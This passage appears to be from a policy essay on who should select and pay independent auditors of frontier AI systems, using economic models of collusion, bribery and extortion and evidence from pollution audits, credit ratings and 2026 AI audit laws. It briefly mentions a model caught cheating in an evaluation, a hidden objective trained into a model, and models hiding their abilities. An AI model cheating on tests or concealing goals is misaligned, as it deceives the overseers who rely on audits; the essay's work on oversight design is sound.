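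Short contracts do not have the same effect as rotation if the same checker can return. OpenAI may invite Apollo or Transluce back after their first reviews, so each may have more reason to please OpenAI than a checker with a guaranteed term would.

Staggering the rotation so that teams overlap reduces the loss of knowledge. If a third of a six-person team changes every year, four people who know the system remain to teach the two newcomers, and nobody stays longer than three years. The newcomers also see the old files and may ask why a finding ended up in an appendix. If each newcomer had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a deal, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the six who arrived over three years would expose it.

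The weakness of overlap is that the four who stay can also teach the newcomers which questions not to ask. The government could reduce this risk by choosing the newcomers itself and having them run some tests before they hear their colleagues' conclusions. It could also replace the team leader with someone from outside the firm, because the leader signs the report and the developer needs the leader's silence most.

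## Who should appoint and pay the checker?

Rotating auditors did not make pollution audits reliable in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996 the state required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and plant operators all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues before their study that the audits were unreliable. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they tested what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditor.

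### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, an auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and air emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each audit team had to include members with relevant science and engineering degrees, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing its certificate if it filed a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

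The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010. Under this system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

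At plants that still hired their own auditors, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, probably because a very low figure would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. Average emissions from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall coming from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest audit because the Board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

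Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. They reported more truthfully at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them. The firms therefore knew how to take accurate readings, so lack of skill was not the main cause of the false ones. General sympathy for industry is also an unlikely cause, because it would have affected a firm's reports at both kinds of plant. Loyalty to a particular client could still have played a part, since random assignment often sent auditors to plants they did not know.

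The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work, even with some back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

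The new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the usual price, but doing the work properly added an estimated 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor who took the new fee and kept inventing readings would have made more money in the short run. The higher fee may have made honest audits affordable, but it can't by itself explain why auditors did them. They probably did so because of the back-checks and the hope of more work under the new system.

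### Does payment matter more than choice?

Credit ratings provide some evidence on payment. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging issuers, the organisations that borrow money by selling the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

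S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, so a general change in its standards is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison cannot show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974.

Having someone other than the developer pay the checker can replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants tilted their ratings towards the paying investor's position. They did so less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the result. A government that pays a checker may also hope for a particular answer, as a later section discusses.

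Vehicle emission tests suggest that letting customers choose their checker matters even when they can't bargain much over the price. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car, and the state restricts what garages may charge. A 2013 study of 28 million tests by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found that garages with more competitors passed more cars. Those garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Thomas Hubbard reported in 2002 that drivers in California were about 30 per cent more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

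These studies did not assign competitors to garages at random, so other differences between areas may explain some of the results. Still, they show that a garage can profit from leniency without being paid more for the current inspection, because the driver comes back for the next one. Several of the new AI laws forbid fees based on the result, but the customer keeps its main source of influence, the choice of whether to hire the same checker again.

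### Six decisions the developer should not make

When the government pays, the developer can no longer use the fee to reward the checker. But the developer may still have a say in who checks it and for how long, and a government could easily allow this out of courtesy. For example, if an official asks the developer which firm it would prefer, every firm has a reason to please the developer.

A random draw from a list of qualified firms removes that reason. The developer should still be able to object to a firm, for example because it also advises a rival, but should do so in writing, and an official should decide whether the objection is justified. A veto over individual staff, like the one OpenAI has over Transluce's team, would let a developer keep out the most persistent people.

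The government should also fix the scope of the review before it draws the checker. Otherwise the developer and the checker can agree on a narrower review, which lets them avoid looking for problems while appearing to act properly. The checker should be able to widen the scope if it finds something odd, and it needs a reserve in its budget so that it doesn't have to ask the developer for more time.

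The government could also push the fee too low, because public bodies often award contracts to the cheapest acceptable bidder. In the worked example, a review costs $10 million, of which $3 million pays for a proper search. A firm that planned only a token search could bid $7 million and win. Plants in Gujarat got much the same result by shopping for cheap audits. A fixed fee that covers the full cost prevents such underbidding, but the government then needs another way to find out which firms do good work.

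The government should base renewal of the checker's contract on the quality of the checker's work, which repeated tests would measure better than the developer's satisfaction would. If a project office instead asks the developer after each review how the checker performed, and the answer affects renewal, the developer can punish a tough checker without spending anything.

Dismissal is harder, because the developer may have a good reason to want the checker gone, such as a member of its staff leaking a trade secret. An official outside the office that manages the AI project could hear such complaints and, where possible, remove one person instead of the whole firm. Before it leaves, the checker should also have to send the government everything it has found, so that having it dismissed would not also suppress its findings.

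The last decision is what the checker may see. As an earlier section explained, the developer's contract can settle this for the project's own models and records. But a contract can't control what the developer's managers privately tell other companies about the checker. A checker that expects to need commercial clients later will care about that, so the government might publish the results of its tests of checkers' work. An accurate but unpopular firm could then show those results to new clients.

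The money could come from taxes or from a pooled assessment fund, as in Gujarat. If the government held back 1 per cent of a $2 billion building contract, it would have $20 million, enough for two reviews, and the developer would have no say over which checkers received it. Developers would probably raise their bids to cover the deduction, so the public would still bear much of the cost. But a developer could not stop contributing after a bad report, as it could with a voluntary fund. American public companies already fund their audit regulator through a compulsory fee.

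### Who hires the auditor under the rules of 2026

None of the main American rules adopted in 2026 requires the government to select or pay an AI developer's auditor.

| Rule | Is an audit compulsory? | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | The developer | The developer | Sets independence and competence rules |
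| California SB 813 | No | Whoever wants the audit | Whoever wants the audit, including the company assessed | Designates qualified organisations |
| California AB 1405 | No | No rule in the official digest | No rule in the official digest | Registers auditors from 2029 and sets rules of conduct |
| White House Accord | No, but the signatories promise one | The developer | The developer | Holds meetings on progress |

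Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the results. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must also give the auditor whatever the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

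These rules should exclude incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but they still let the developer look for the most lenient of the remaining firms. The law firms' accounts mention no rule against changing auditor each year. The developer also strongly influences the audit's scope. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as requiring each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, covering subjects such as cybersecurity and the internal use of models. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on those frameworks. A developer with an unambitious framework could therefore pass the audit.

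California's two laws concentrate on the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first, which gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the company they assess market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation whose conflicts of interest impair its independence. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation.

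SB 813 gives developers a reason to hire an auditor. If someone later sues over harm caused by an AI system, the bill makes an audit that met the standards relevant evidence, though not conclusive. But a developer that wants an audit mainly for use in court has little reason to choose a demanding auditor.

AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers from 2029, and anyone may report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while they work on its audit. This ban closes part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 standard. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would restrict job moves further, but neither AB 1405 nor cooling-off periods alone would stop the developer from choosing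 its auditor.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but the Accord's published terms leave the question open.

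The Accord requires an independent committee of each company's board to receive the auditor's reports. This could protect an auditor from managers who dislike its findings. In financial auditing, American law also makes a similar committee responsible for appointing the auditor and setting its pay. The Accord's timetable suggests that its committees have a weaker role. The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, but CNA reports that the committees need not meet to review compliance until the end of January. Managers may therefore have chosen the auditor before the committee first meets.

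Letting private developers hire their own auditors has some advantages. The companies pay for the checks on their own products, and the state does not have to vouch for a particular auditor. Laws that take this choice away from companies have also proved hard to pass. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress settled for a study and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. A government that runs its own AI project can assign an auditor more easily, because it can write the assignment into its contracts with the developer and the auditor without passing a new law.

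### Would a random draw send unskilled checkers?

Testing an advanced AI system takes rare skills, and a random draw gives a poor firm the same chance as a good one. Suppose five firms apply. Three can prove the fault in 50 per cent of unsafe systems, and the other two in only 10 per cent. A draw would find proof in 34 per cent of unsafe systems on average. A government that knew which firms were good could choose one of them and reach 50 per cent. A fixed fee makes the problem worse, since good firms cannot earn more by being better.

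If the developer chose the checker and wanted a clean report, it would pick one of the two weak firms, and the figure would fall to 10 per cent. It wouldn't need to bribe anyone. So a draw is worse than a choice by a well-informed government, but may be much better than letting a developer shop around.

The government can also screen firms before the draw. In Gujarat, only certified auditors could take part, and the researchers gave more plants to firms with more certified teams. For AI, government staff could plant flaws in a model, give it to each applicant, and see who finds them. In a similar exercise at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective that their colleagues had trained into a model. The fourth team had less access to the model and its training data, so a fair test would have to give every applicant the same access.

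If the screening worked perfectly, the government would draw from the three good firms and reach 50 per cent. If one weak firm got through, the average would fall to 40 per cent. Screening will work less well for unfamiliar dangers, because a firm that finds planted flaws may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant. The government could hold separate draws for different subjects, so that a firm skilled in cybersecurity does not end up judging biological risks.

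Strict screening also creates a problem by leaving few firms to draw from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. With only three, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them before every draw, and can resume an old deal when a firm is drawn again. In the rotation example, the developer owes the checker a $50 million favour. If there is one review a year, with a fresh draw among three firms each time, continuing the deal is worth about $32 million to the developer. That is less than the favour, so the developer would break its promise and the deal fails. With four reviews a year, continuing is worth about $129 million, so the deal survives.

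These figures would be much the same if the three firms took turns. The draw's main advantage is that the developer can't save a risky model for a friendly checker's turn. Its main disadvantage is that a firm may be drawn several times in a row, or go undrawn for so many years that its knowledge is out of date. A government could draw a firm for a term of several reviews instead of for each one, which would preserve more of what the checker learns but give it and the developer more time to make a collusive deal.

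If only one or two firms pass the screening, a draw achieves little. The government might then do the most sensitive checks with its own staff. Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues, who compared auditing in nine other settings in 2024, recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to the inside of a model. They thought private firms under public supervision could handle most audits of security and management, and tests that only use a model from the outside. A developer can't win over a public employee with free computing time for a private research programme, although it can still offer the employee a job. Recruitment is the harder problem. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this work, and developers and private checkers are trying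 to hire the same people.

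## What should the checker be paid for?

A government that appoints and pays the checker still has to decide what to pay for. In Gujarat, part of the auditors' pay eventually depended on accurate readings. An AI checker supplies hours of testing, proof of particular faults, and an opinion on whether the system is safe. The government can pay for any of these, and its choice affects the checker's reasons to search for faults, keep quiet about them or raise a false alarm.

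### Four ways to pay

| Form of pay | Effect on collusion | Effect on effort | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | A small favour can buy silence | No reward for searching | No reason to raise them |
| Reward per verified finding | Deters it if the reward is large enough | Rewards searching while faults are common | Few if the government can verify findings, many if it can't |
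| Pay for documented effort | Does not stop the checker from hiding a finding | Rewards work that shows up in records | No reason to raise them |
| Deferred pay, lost if a hidden fault later appears | Deters it if hidden faults often come to light in time | Rewards searching | Encourages vague warnings |

In the worked example, the government had to offer $70 million for each finding, and $30 million of that was needed only to make a $3 million search worthwhile. If the checker can document a proper search, the government can pay the $3 million directly and cut the reward to $40 million. If the checker's pay must always cover its $8 million in bills, this lowers the average cost of a review from $15 million to $12 million.

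AI tests suit this kind of pay because they leave detailed records, and the government can rerun a sample. But a log of 5,000 tests does not show whether the checker chose the tests most likely to expose a fault. A checker that had agreed to go easy on the developer could keep thorough records of an undemanding review. The $40 million reward also has to stay, because a checker can be paid for searching and still hide what it found.

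With deferred pay, the checker loses money if a fault it did not report comes to light later. The sum at stake has to be larger than the reward it replaces, because some faults never come to light. If half of them surface in time, the checker must stand to lose $140 million to have as much reason to search and report as a $70 million reward would give it. A firm that earns $10 million per review cannot put that much at risk. If the government deferred $5 million of each fee, the reward could fall only to $67.5 million. If one missed fault cancelled the deferred pay from ten reviews, the reward could fall to $45 million. However, a checker that had already hidden one fault would then have less to lose by hiding another.

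An honest checker would sometimes lose its deferred pay too. It misses one unsafe system in every ten reviews, and half of those faults come to light, so it would lose the money after about one review in 20. The government could cancel the pay only when records show that the checker knew about the fault. That would be fairer, but would also reward a checker for not looking or for keeping poor records. If any warning counts as disclosure, a checker can protect its pay by filling every report with vague doubts, so only specific warnings should count.

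### Which findings can earn a reward

A reward for findings is safe only if the government can tell a real finding from an invented one. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) gives the example of a police officer who says that a driver ran a red light. His word may be the only evidence, so a reward may tempt him to accuse innocent drivers. His claim is soft information, which means nobody can verify it and he can invent a violation or hide a real one.

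Economists drew the distinction between hard and soft information for audits and factories, and applying it to AI is an inference. A prompt that reliably triggers a security flaw is hard evidence. Judgements that a system is unlikely to deceive its overseers, or that a fault is serious enough to delay release, are soft, because two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained both kinds of finding. Anyone with the transcripts could check the cases of cheating, but METR's view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art rested partly on judgement.

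Much of the evidence that a system is safe falls between hard and soft. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* distinguishes evidence that nobody can forge from evidence that the supervisor can forge with the agent's help. A clean test result is often the second kind, because the checker could not fake one alone but could if the developer supplied a specially prepared version of its model. In Cont's model, such evidence is worth no more to the principal than an unsupported opinion. The government can make a clean result harder to forge by running the tests on its own machines, with a copy of the developer's model that it knows is genuine.

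Even with hard evidence, the government has to be careful about what it counts as verified. Suppose a checker runs 100 tests on a safe model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a fault by luck. The checker will almost certainly find at least one apparent fault. If the government repeats each failed test once with fresh samples, the chance that any false finding survives drops to about 22 per cent, and a second repeat cuts it to about 1 per cent. With $70 million at stake, two repeats would be cheap. The contract also needs to define in advance how serious a failure must be to count, because a determined tester can make almost any model fail at something.

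Rewards for provable findings also influence where the checker looks. They usefully encourage a checker that suspects a model of hiding its abilities to design a test that would prove it. But they give the checker less reason to spend time on worries it could never prove, just as the teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's example neglects what the tests do not measure. The government could have one team look for provable problems and another write the overall opinion, and pay the second team a flat fee.

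### How a reward becomes a threat

If the government paid $70 million for an unprovable opinion that a system is dangerous, the checker could give that opinion about every system. The developer's best counteroffer, $100 million in favours, is worth only $40 million to the checker, so the checker would do better to file the false report. The reward that prevents collusion when the checker must provide hard evidence would therefore produce a false alarm in every review.

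Rewards can also cause trouble when the checker can forge evidence only with the developer's help. Khalil and colleagues study this case, using "bribery" for a payment to make a report more favourable and "extortion" for a payment that the checker obtains by threatening to make the report less favourable.

Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose the developer receives a $20 million bonus if the checker proves that it did the agreed safety work, but the checker finds nothing conclusive. The two could forge the proof together, for instance by backdating test records. The developer would spend up to $20 million on favours in return, but these would be worth only $8 million to the checker. To prevent the forgery, the government offers the checker $8 million for reporting that it found nothing conclusive.

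Suppose the developer did the work and the checker has genuine proof of it. Reporting the proof earns the checker nothing extra, while hiding it earns $8 million. The checker can therefore credibly threaten to hide the proof unless the developer, which has done nothing wrong, grants it favours. The government could pay $8 million for proof as well, but then forgery would be profitable again, because the checker would receive $8 million for either report and could also take the developer's favours.

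This problem does not arise if nobody can forge the proof. The government then does not need to pay for an inconclusive report, so the checker gains nothing by hiding good news and its threat to do so is not credible.

When forgery is possible, the government could give the developer the same bonus for an inconclusive report as for proof. This prevents both bribery and extortion, but it also rewards a developer that skipped the work and got lucky. In the model, the checker is then worth using only if it finds conclusive evidence often enough. According to *Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2010), the government may spend less if it tolerates some bribery but no extortion. Suppose the bonus is $20 million. A developer with inconclusive records that has to give $10 million in favours for a forged proof keeps only half of the bonus, while a developer with genuine proof keeps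 all of it. The bribe therefore works like a fine for not having proof. Extortion takes money from a developer that did the work, which weakens the incentive to do it.

Henke (2015), in *Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium*, finds the same tolerance of bribery in a model of tax audits, but adds people who will not pay bribes. In the example, an honest developer with inconclusive records would lose the whole $20 million, while a dishonest one would lose only half. A government that tolerated bribery would therefore put the more honest developers at a disadvantage.

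False alarms also weaken the developer's reasons to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) conclude in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* that bribery, extortion and false accusations all reduce deterrence. Suppose carelessness raises the chance of a proven fault from 10 to 20 per cent, and each proven fault costs the developer $100 million. Care then saves the developer an average of $10 million. If the checker can also extort $30 million whenever it finds nothing, that saving falls to $7 million, because the developer pays even when its system is clean.

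Extortion is not always worse than bribery, however. Khalil and colleagues note that in Polinsky and Shavell's model it can be best to deter bribery and allow extortion, for instance when few innocent people could be framed. That model relies on honest outside enforcers, which Khalil and colleagues' own model lacks. For AI, rewarding the checker only for reproducible failures would leave few innocent developers open to threats.

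Even a small checker may be able to extort a large AI company. Khalil and colleagues find that good opportunities elsewhere protect the agent (here, the developer), and a developer with a large commercial business has plenty. But they also find that extortion becomes a more serious problem when the agent has more bargaining power. A strong bargainer pays smaller bribes, so bribes penalize it less, and the principal has to offer the supervisor (the checker) a larger reward. That larger reward makes the supervisor's threat credible.

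### How to get value from an opinion

A government will need soft judgements about AI whether or not it can reward them. Tirole suggested that such information becomes useless once the supervisor and the agent collude, but there are exceptions in later models. In Cont's model, an opinion keeps some value if it is accurate enough and side payments lose value in transfer, as they do in the worked example (k = 0.4).

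Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, find another exception, which depends on what the two parties know about each other. In their model, a producer knows whether its costs are high or low. The supervisor sees only a clue about those costs and can lie to the principal about it. Before they report, the supervisor may offer the producer a secret deal about what both will say.

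To price this deal, the supervisor needs to know what a lie is worth to the producer. That depends on costs only the producer knows, and the producer has an incentive to understate the value. The supervisor must choose between a high price that the producer may refuse and a low one that gives up money. As a result, the two do not always settle on the lie that would earn them the most together. The principal can design the official payments to exploit this, which makes collusion cheaper to prevent and the supervisor's clue useful even though nobody can verify it.

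For example, suppose a checker thinks a favourable opinion is equally likely to be worth $10 million or $100 million to the developer. If the checker asks for $100 million in favours, it will get them half the time, an average of $50 million. That is more than the $10 million it could be sure of getting by asking for less, so it asks for $100 million, and half the time the deal falls through.

In this model, a supervisor that knew the producer's costs exactly would have nothing to haggle over with the producer. The two would act as one business, and the supervisor's reports would be worthless to the principal. A supervisor that knew nothing would also be worthless, so the best accuracy is somewhere in between. An evaluator who works inside the developer's offices will learn a lot about what a delay would cost the company, which makes it easier for the two to agree on a deal. This drawback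 of embedding probably matters less than the faults that an embedded evaluator can find and prove.

A second way to get value from an opinion is to appoint the checker early. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, find that a supervisor with unverifiable information is useful only if the principal appoints it before the agent decides how hard to work. A supervisor appointed later cannot influence that decision, so it will make whichever deal or threat pays it best, regardless of what it has seen, and the principal learns nothing from its report.

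A supervisor appointed at the start can influence the agent's work. If the principal pays both more when the project succeeds, the supervisor wants the agent to work hard. The agent will do so only if it expects fair treatment, so the supervisor gains by promising not to extort money later. In the model, it makes no difference when the supervisor is appointed if the evidence is hard.

This result supports hiring an AI checker before training begins and tying some of its pay to how safely the system performs in use. However, serious accidents may be too rare to make this a good measure of the developer's care. A badly chosen measure could also do harm, since a checker that earned a bonus for an on-time launch would want the system to launch. The supervisor must also be able to keep its promise, and hiring the checker early gives capture more time to develop.

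### Why bounties can stop working

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) directly examines pay for AI checkers. It models a market in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI company must use one. A regulator can be high-quality, which costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, or low-quality, which costs nothing and catches nobody. Each company sees which kind it faces, and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality.

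If the government cannot tell high-quality regulators from low-quality ones, a flat payment doesn't help, because both receive it and the low-quality regulator still has lower costs. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A vigilance payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from a regulator it discovers has missed an unsafe company. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns after costs when either payment is 1.2 units.

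| How the companies behave | Bounty: high-quality | Bounty: low-quality | Vigilance: high-quality | Vigilance: low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A high-quality regulator deters the companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover what it spent on quality. It then stops spending, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator would still not collect it. With vigilance payments, the same regulator earns 0.2 for deterring unsafe behaviour, while a low-quality one loses its payment.

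Vigilance payments have weaknesses too. When companies are always safe, low-quality regulators earn more than high-quality ones, so regulators may grow complacent and companies may drift back to taking risks. A payment of 1.2 is also too small to make investing in quality worthwhile for regulators when companies are always unsafe. Bova and colleagues find that a larger payment would get more regulators to invest, but would also slow companies whose risks are worth taking. They consider larger payments justified when an accident would do great harm to the public.

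These results come from an evolutionary model in which regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn more, not from data on real regulators and companies. The finding that bounties fail also depends on the assumption that safe companies give regulators nothing to find. In the worked example, a careful developer can still build an unsafe system, so a bounty still gives the checker some incentive to look for problems. That incentive weakens as developers improve, because findings become rarer and the reward has to grow to compensate.

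Bova and colleagues leave collusion for later work, but collusion would make vigilance payments much more expensive. If half of all missed faults are later discovered, a checker in the worked example must stand to lose $60 million for searching to be worthwhile. That rises to $140 million if the developer can also offer favours. The government must also be able to discover what the checker missed. Planted faults, like those it might use to screen applicants, would reveal this sooner than accidents would.

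Bova and colleagues also warn that regulators who depend on bounties for income may fake or exaggerate findings, especially when companies are behaving well. Evaluators paid a flat fee can have the same incentive if they win work mainly by being known for exposing unsafe models.

### When tolerating some collusion is cheaper

Kofman and Lawarrée found in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) that tolerating some collusion can be cheaper than rewarding honest and dishonest auditors alike. Henke adds that this holds only if auditors are likely enough to be honest.

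In the worked example, suppose nine checkers in ten would search properly and report everything for a flat fee of $10 million, and the tenth would hide whatever it found. If checkers cannot bear risk, preventing collusion raises the average cost of a review to $15 million, which adds $500 million over 100 reviews. An honest checker would find proof in ten of those reviews, so with one checker in ten dishonest, about one finding would be hidden. Preventing collusion is therefore worth the money if a hidden finding does more than $500 million of harm on average. If only half of checkers were honest, the threshold would be $100 million.

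In most industries, a single hidden fault does far less than $500 million of harm. But a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion accident amounts to $500 million in expected harm, so there is little reason to tolerate collusion over a system that could cause a catastrophe. There is also no reason to tolerate it if the checker can bear the risk of an uneven income, because preventing collusion then costs the government nothing extra.

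Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, give a different reason to tolerate collusion. In their model, a supervisor watches two agents and sometimes gets a random result instead of the truth, so an agent who worked hard can be punished even when the supervisor reports honestly. Allowing some collusion lets that agent get the mistake corrected. This is cheapest only when the supervisor is moderately accurate. With a very accurate supervisor, or with a single agent, it is better to prevent collusion. The argument therefore does not apply to a public project with one developer. Even with two developers, tolerating collusion would be risky, because hard work does not guarantee a safe AI system and a bad report on a hard-working developer might be correct.

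All three arguments for tolerance come from models in which the report determines only how much people earn. A government would also use an AI checker's report to decide whether to release the system, so a forged proof could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

Tolerating collusion may still make sense when money is short. In the example, spending $500 million to prevent collusion would uncover one more unsafe system in 100 reviews. If the same money could improve the checkers' tests so that they prove the fault in 60 per cent of unsafe systems instead of 50, the honest checkers alone would uncover almost two more. Che and colleagues likewise argue that improving the supervisor's accuracy is more desirable than allowing collusion. Nobody knows what better tests would cost for frontier AI, but a government should compare the two options before it spends everything on preventing collusion.

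## Does punishing the developer harder make the checking better?

The developer in the worked example loses $100 million when the checker reports a fault. The government sets part of that loss in the developer's contract, and it might expect a larger loss to make systems safer. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that heavy fines can take the place of frequent inspections, but this works only if the inspectors report what they find. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 billion fine deters a risk-neutral firm as much as a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine, and it requires far fewer inspections.

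### Why a heavier penalty raises the bribe

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model an auditor and a manager who can collude. Shareholders employ the manager, who knows more about the business than they do, and the auditor's imperfect report affects what the manager earns. A heavier punishment makes the auditor's silence worth more to the manager, so he can offer a larger bribe, and the shareholders have to spend more to prevent collusion. Kofman and Lawarrée conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even if there is no limit on punishments, nobody minds risk and audits are free.

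If the government adds a $100 million penalty for a proven fault, D doubles to $200 million, and the reward needed to make the checker report rises from $40 million to $80 million. Since one review in ten produces proof, the average cost per review rises from $4 million to $8 million. The penalty brings in an average of $10 million per review, which is more than the increase. However, the developer will probably ask for a higher price to make up for the penalties it expects to pay, because even a careful developer will sometimes build an unsafe system.

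The result is worse if the government raises the penalty and leaves the reward at $40 million. The developer can then buy the checker's silence with slightly more than $100 million in favours and save almost $100 million. A fault still costs the developer about $100 million, so it has no more reason to be careful than before, and the government no longer hears about the faults.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, describe an extreme case in which side payments lose no value in transfer. The auditor's reward must then equal everything the principal recovers from the agent, so the principal makes no money from the report. They call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme. A government would still want such a report about an AI system, because it could use the report to stop a dangerous release.

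As Acemoglu (1994) points out in *Monitoring and Collusion*, these models assume that secret deals are binding. Real ones are not, but that may not do much to prevent collusion. In the rotation example, the largest favour the developer could credibly promise was about $66 million. If D doubles, the developer has twice as much to gain from keeping the deal going and can credibly promise about $131 million.

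A shortage of suitable favours would make more difference. Acemoglu's first model has a fixed limit on the bribe. If early access worth $5 million to the checker were the only favour available, a $5 million reward would be enough to get a finding reported, however heavy the developer's penalty. But the developer could also offer consulting work or investment, which have no such obvious limit.

### Punishing a hidden fault

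Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model has two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but are assumed never to collude. The best contract may call for external audits at random, so that the shareholders do not pay for one every time. An AI checker with desks in the developer's offices is more like the internal auditor. A government team that has no other dealings with the developer is closer to the external one, though any real team could be corrupted.

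Random visits also reduce what the developer gains by hiding a fault:

D = cost if reported − (chance of later discovery × cost if discovered later)

Suppose a reported fault costs the developer $100 million. An independent team re-examines one system in five and finds any fault the checker has hidden, which costs the developer $250 million. D is 100 − (0.2 × 250) = $50 million, and the reward falls to $20 million. So a penalty for a reported fault makes honest checking more expensive, while an extra penalty for a hidden fault makes it cheaper. But the developer would pay up to $250 million to silence the independent team, so the extra penalty works only if that team is much harder to bribe than the regular checker.

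The government also has to commit itself to these visits in advance. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study a principal that cannot commit itself this way, in a model where the drawback of collusion is the risk of being caught later. They find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud.

If some auditors are honest, heavy penalties also strengthen the case for tolerating some collusion. Kofman and Lawarrée found that when the punishment is high enough, tolerating collusion is always the better choice. For AI, the main objection to tolerating it is still the risk of releasing an unsafe system.

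### The case for weaker incentives

The government can give the developer less to lose instead of outbidding it. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, conclude that this is the best response when a regulator might be captured. In their model, Congress pays a firm to produce something and relies on an agency for information about the firm's technology. The firm knows its natural costs and can work to reduce them. Congress sees only the final cost, but the agency sometimes finds proof of whether the firm's costs are naturally low or high. Like the agent with an easy job in Tirole's 1986 article, a low-cost firm can profit by pretending to have high costs, so it is willing to pay the agency to hide the proof.

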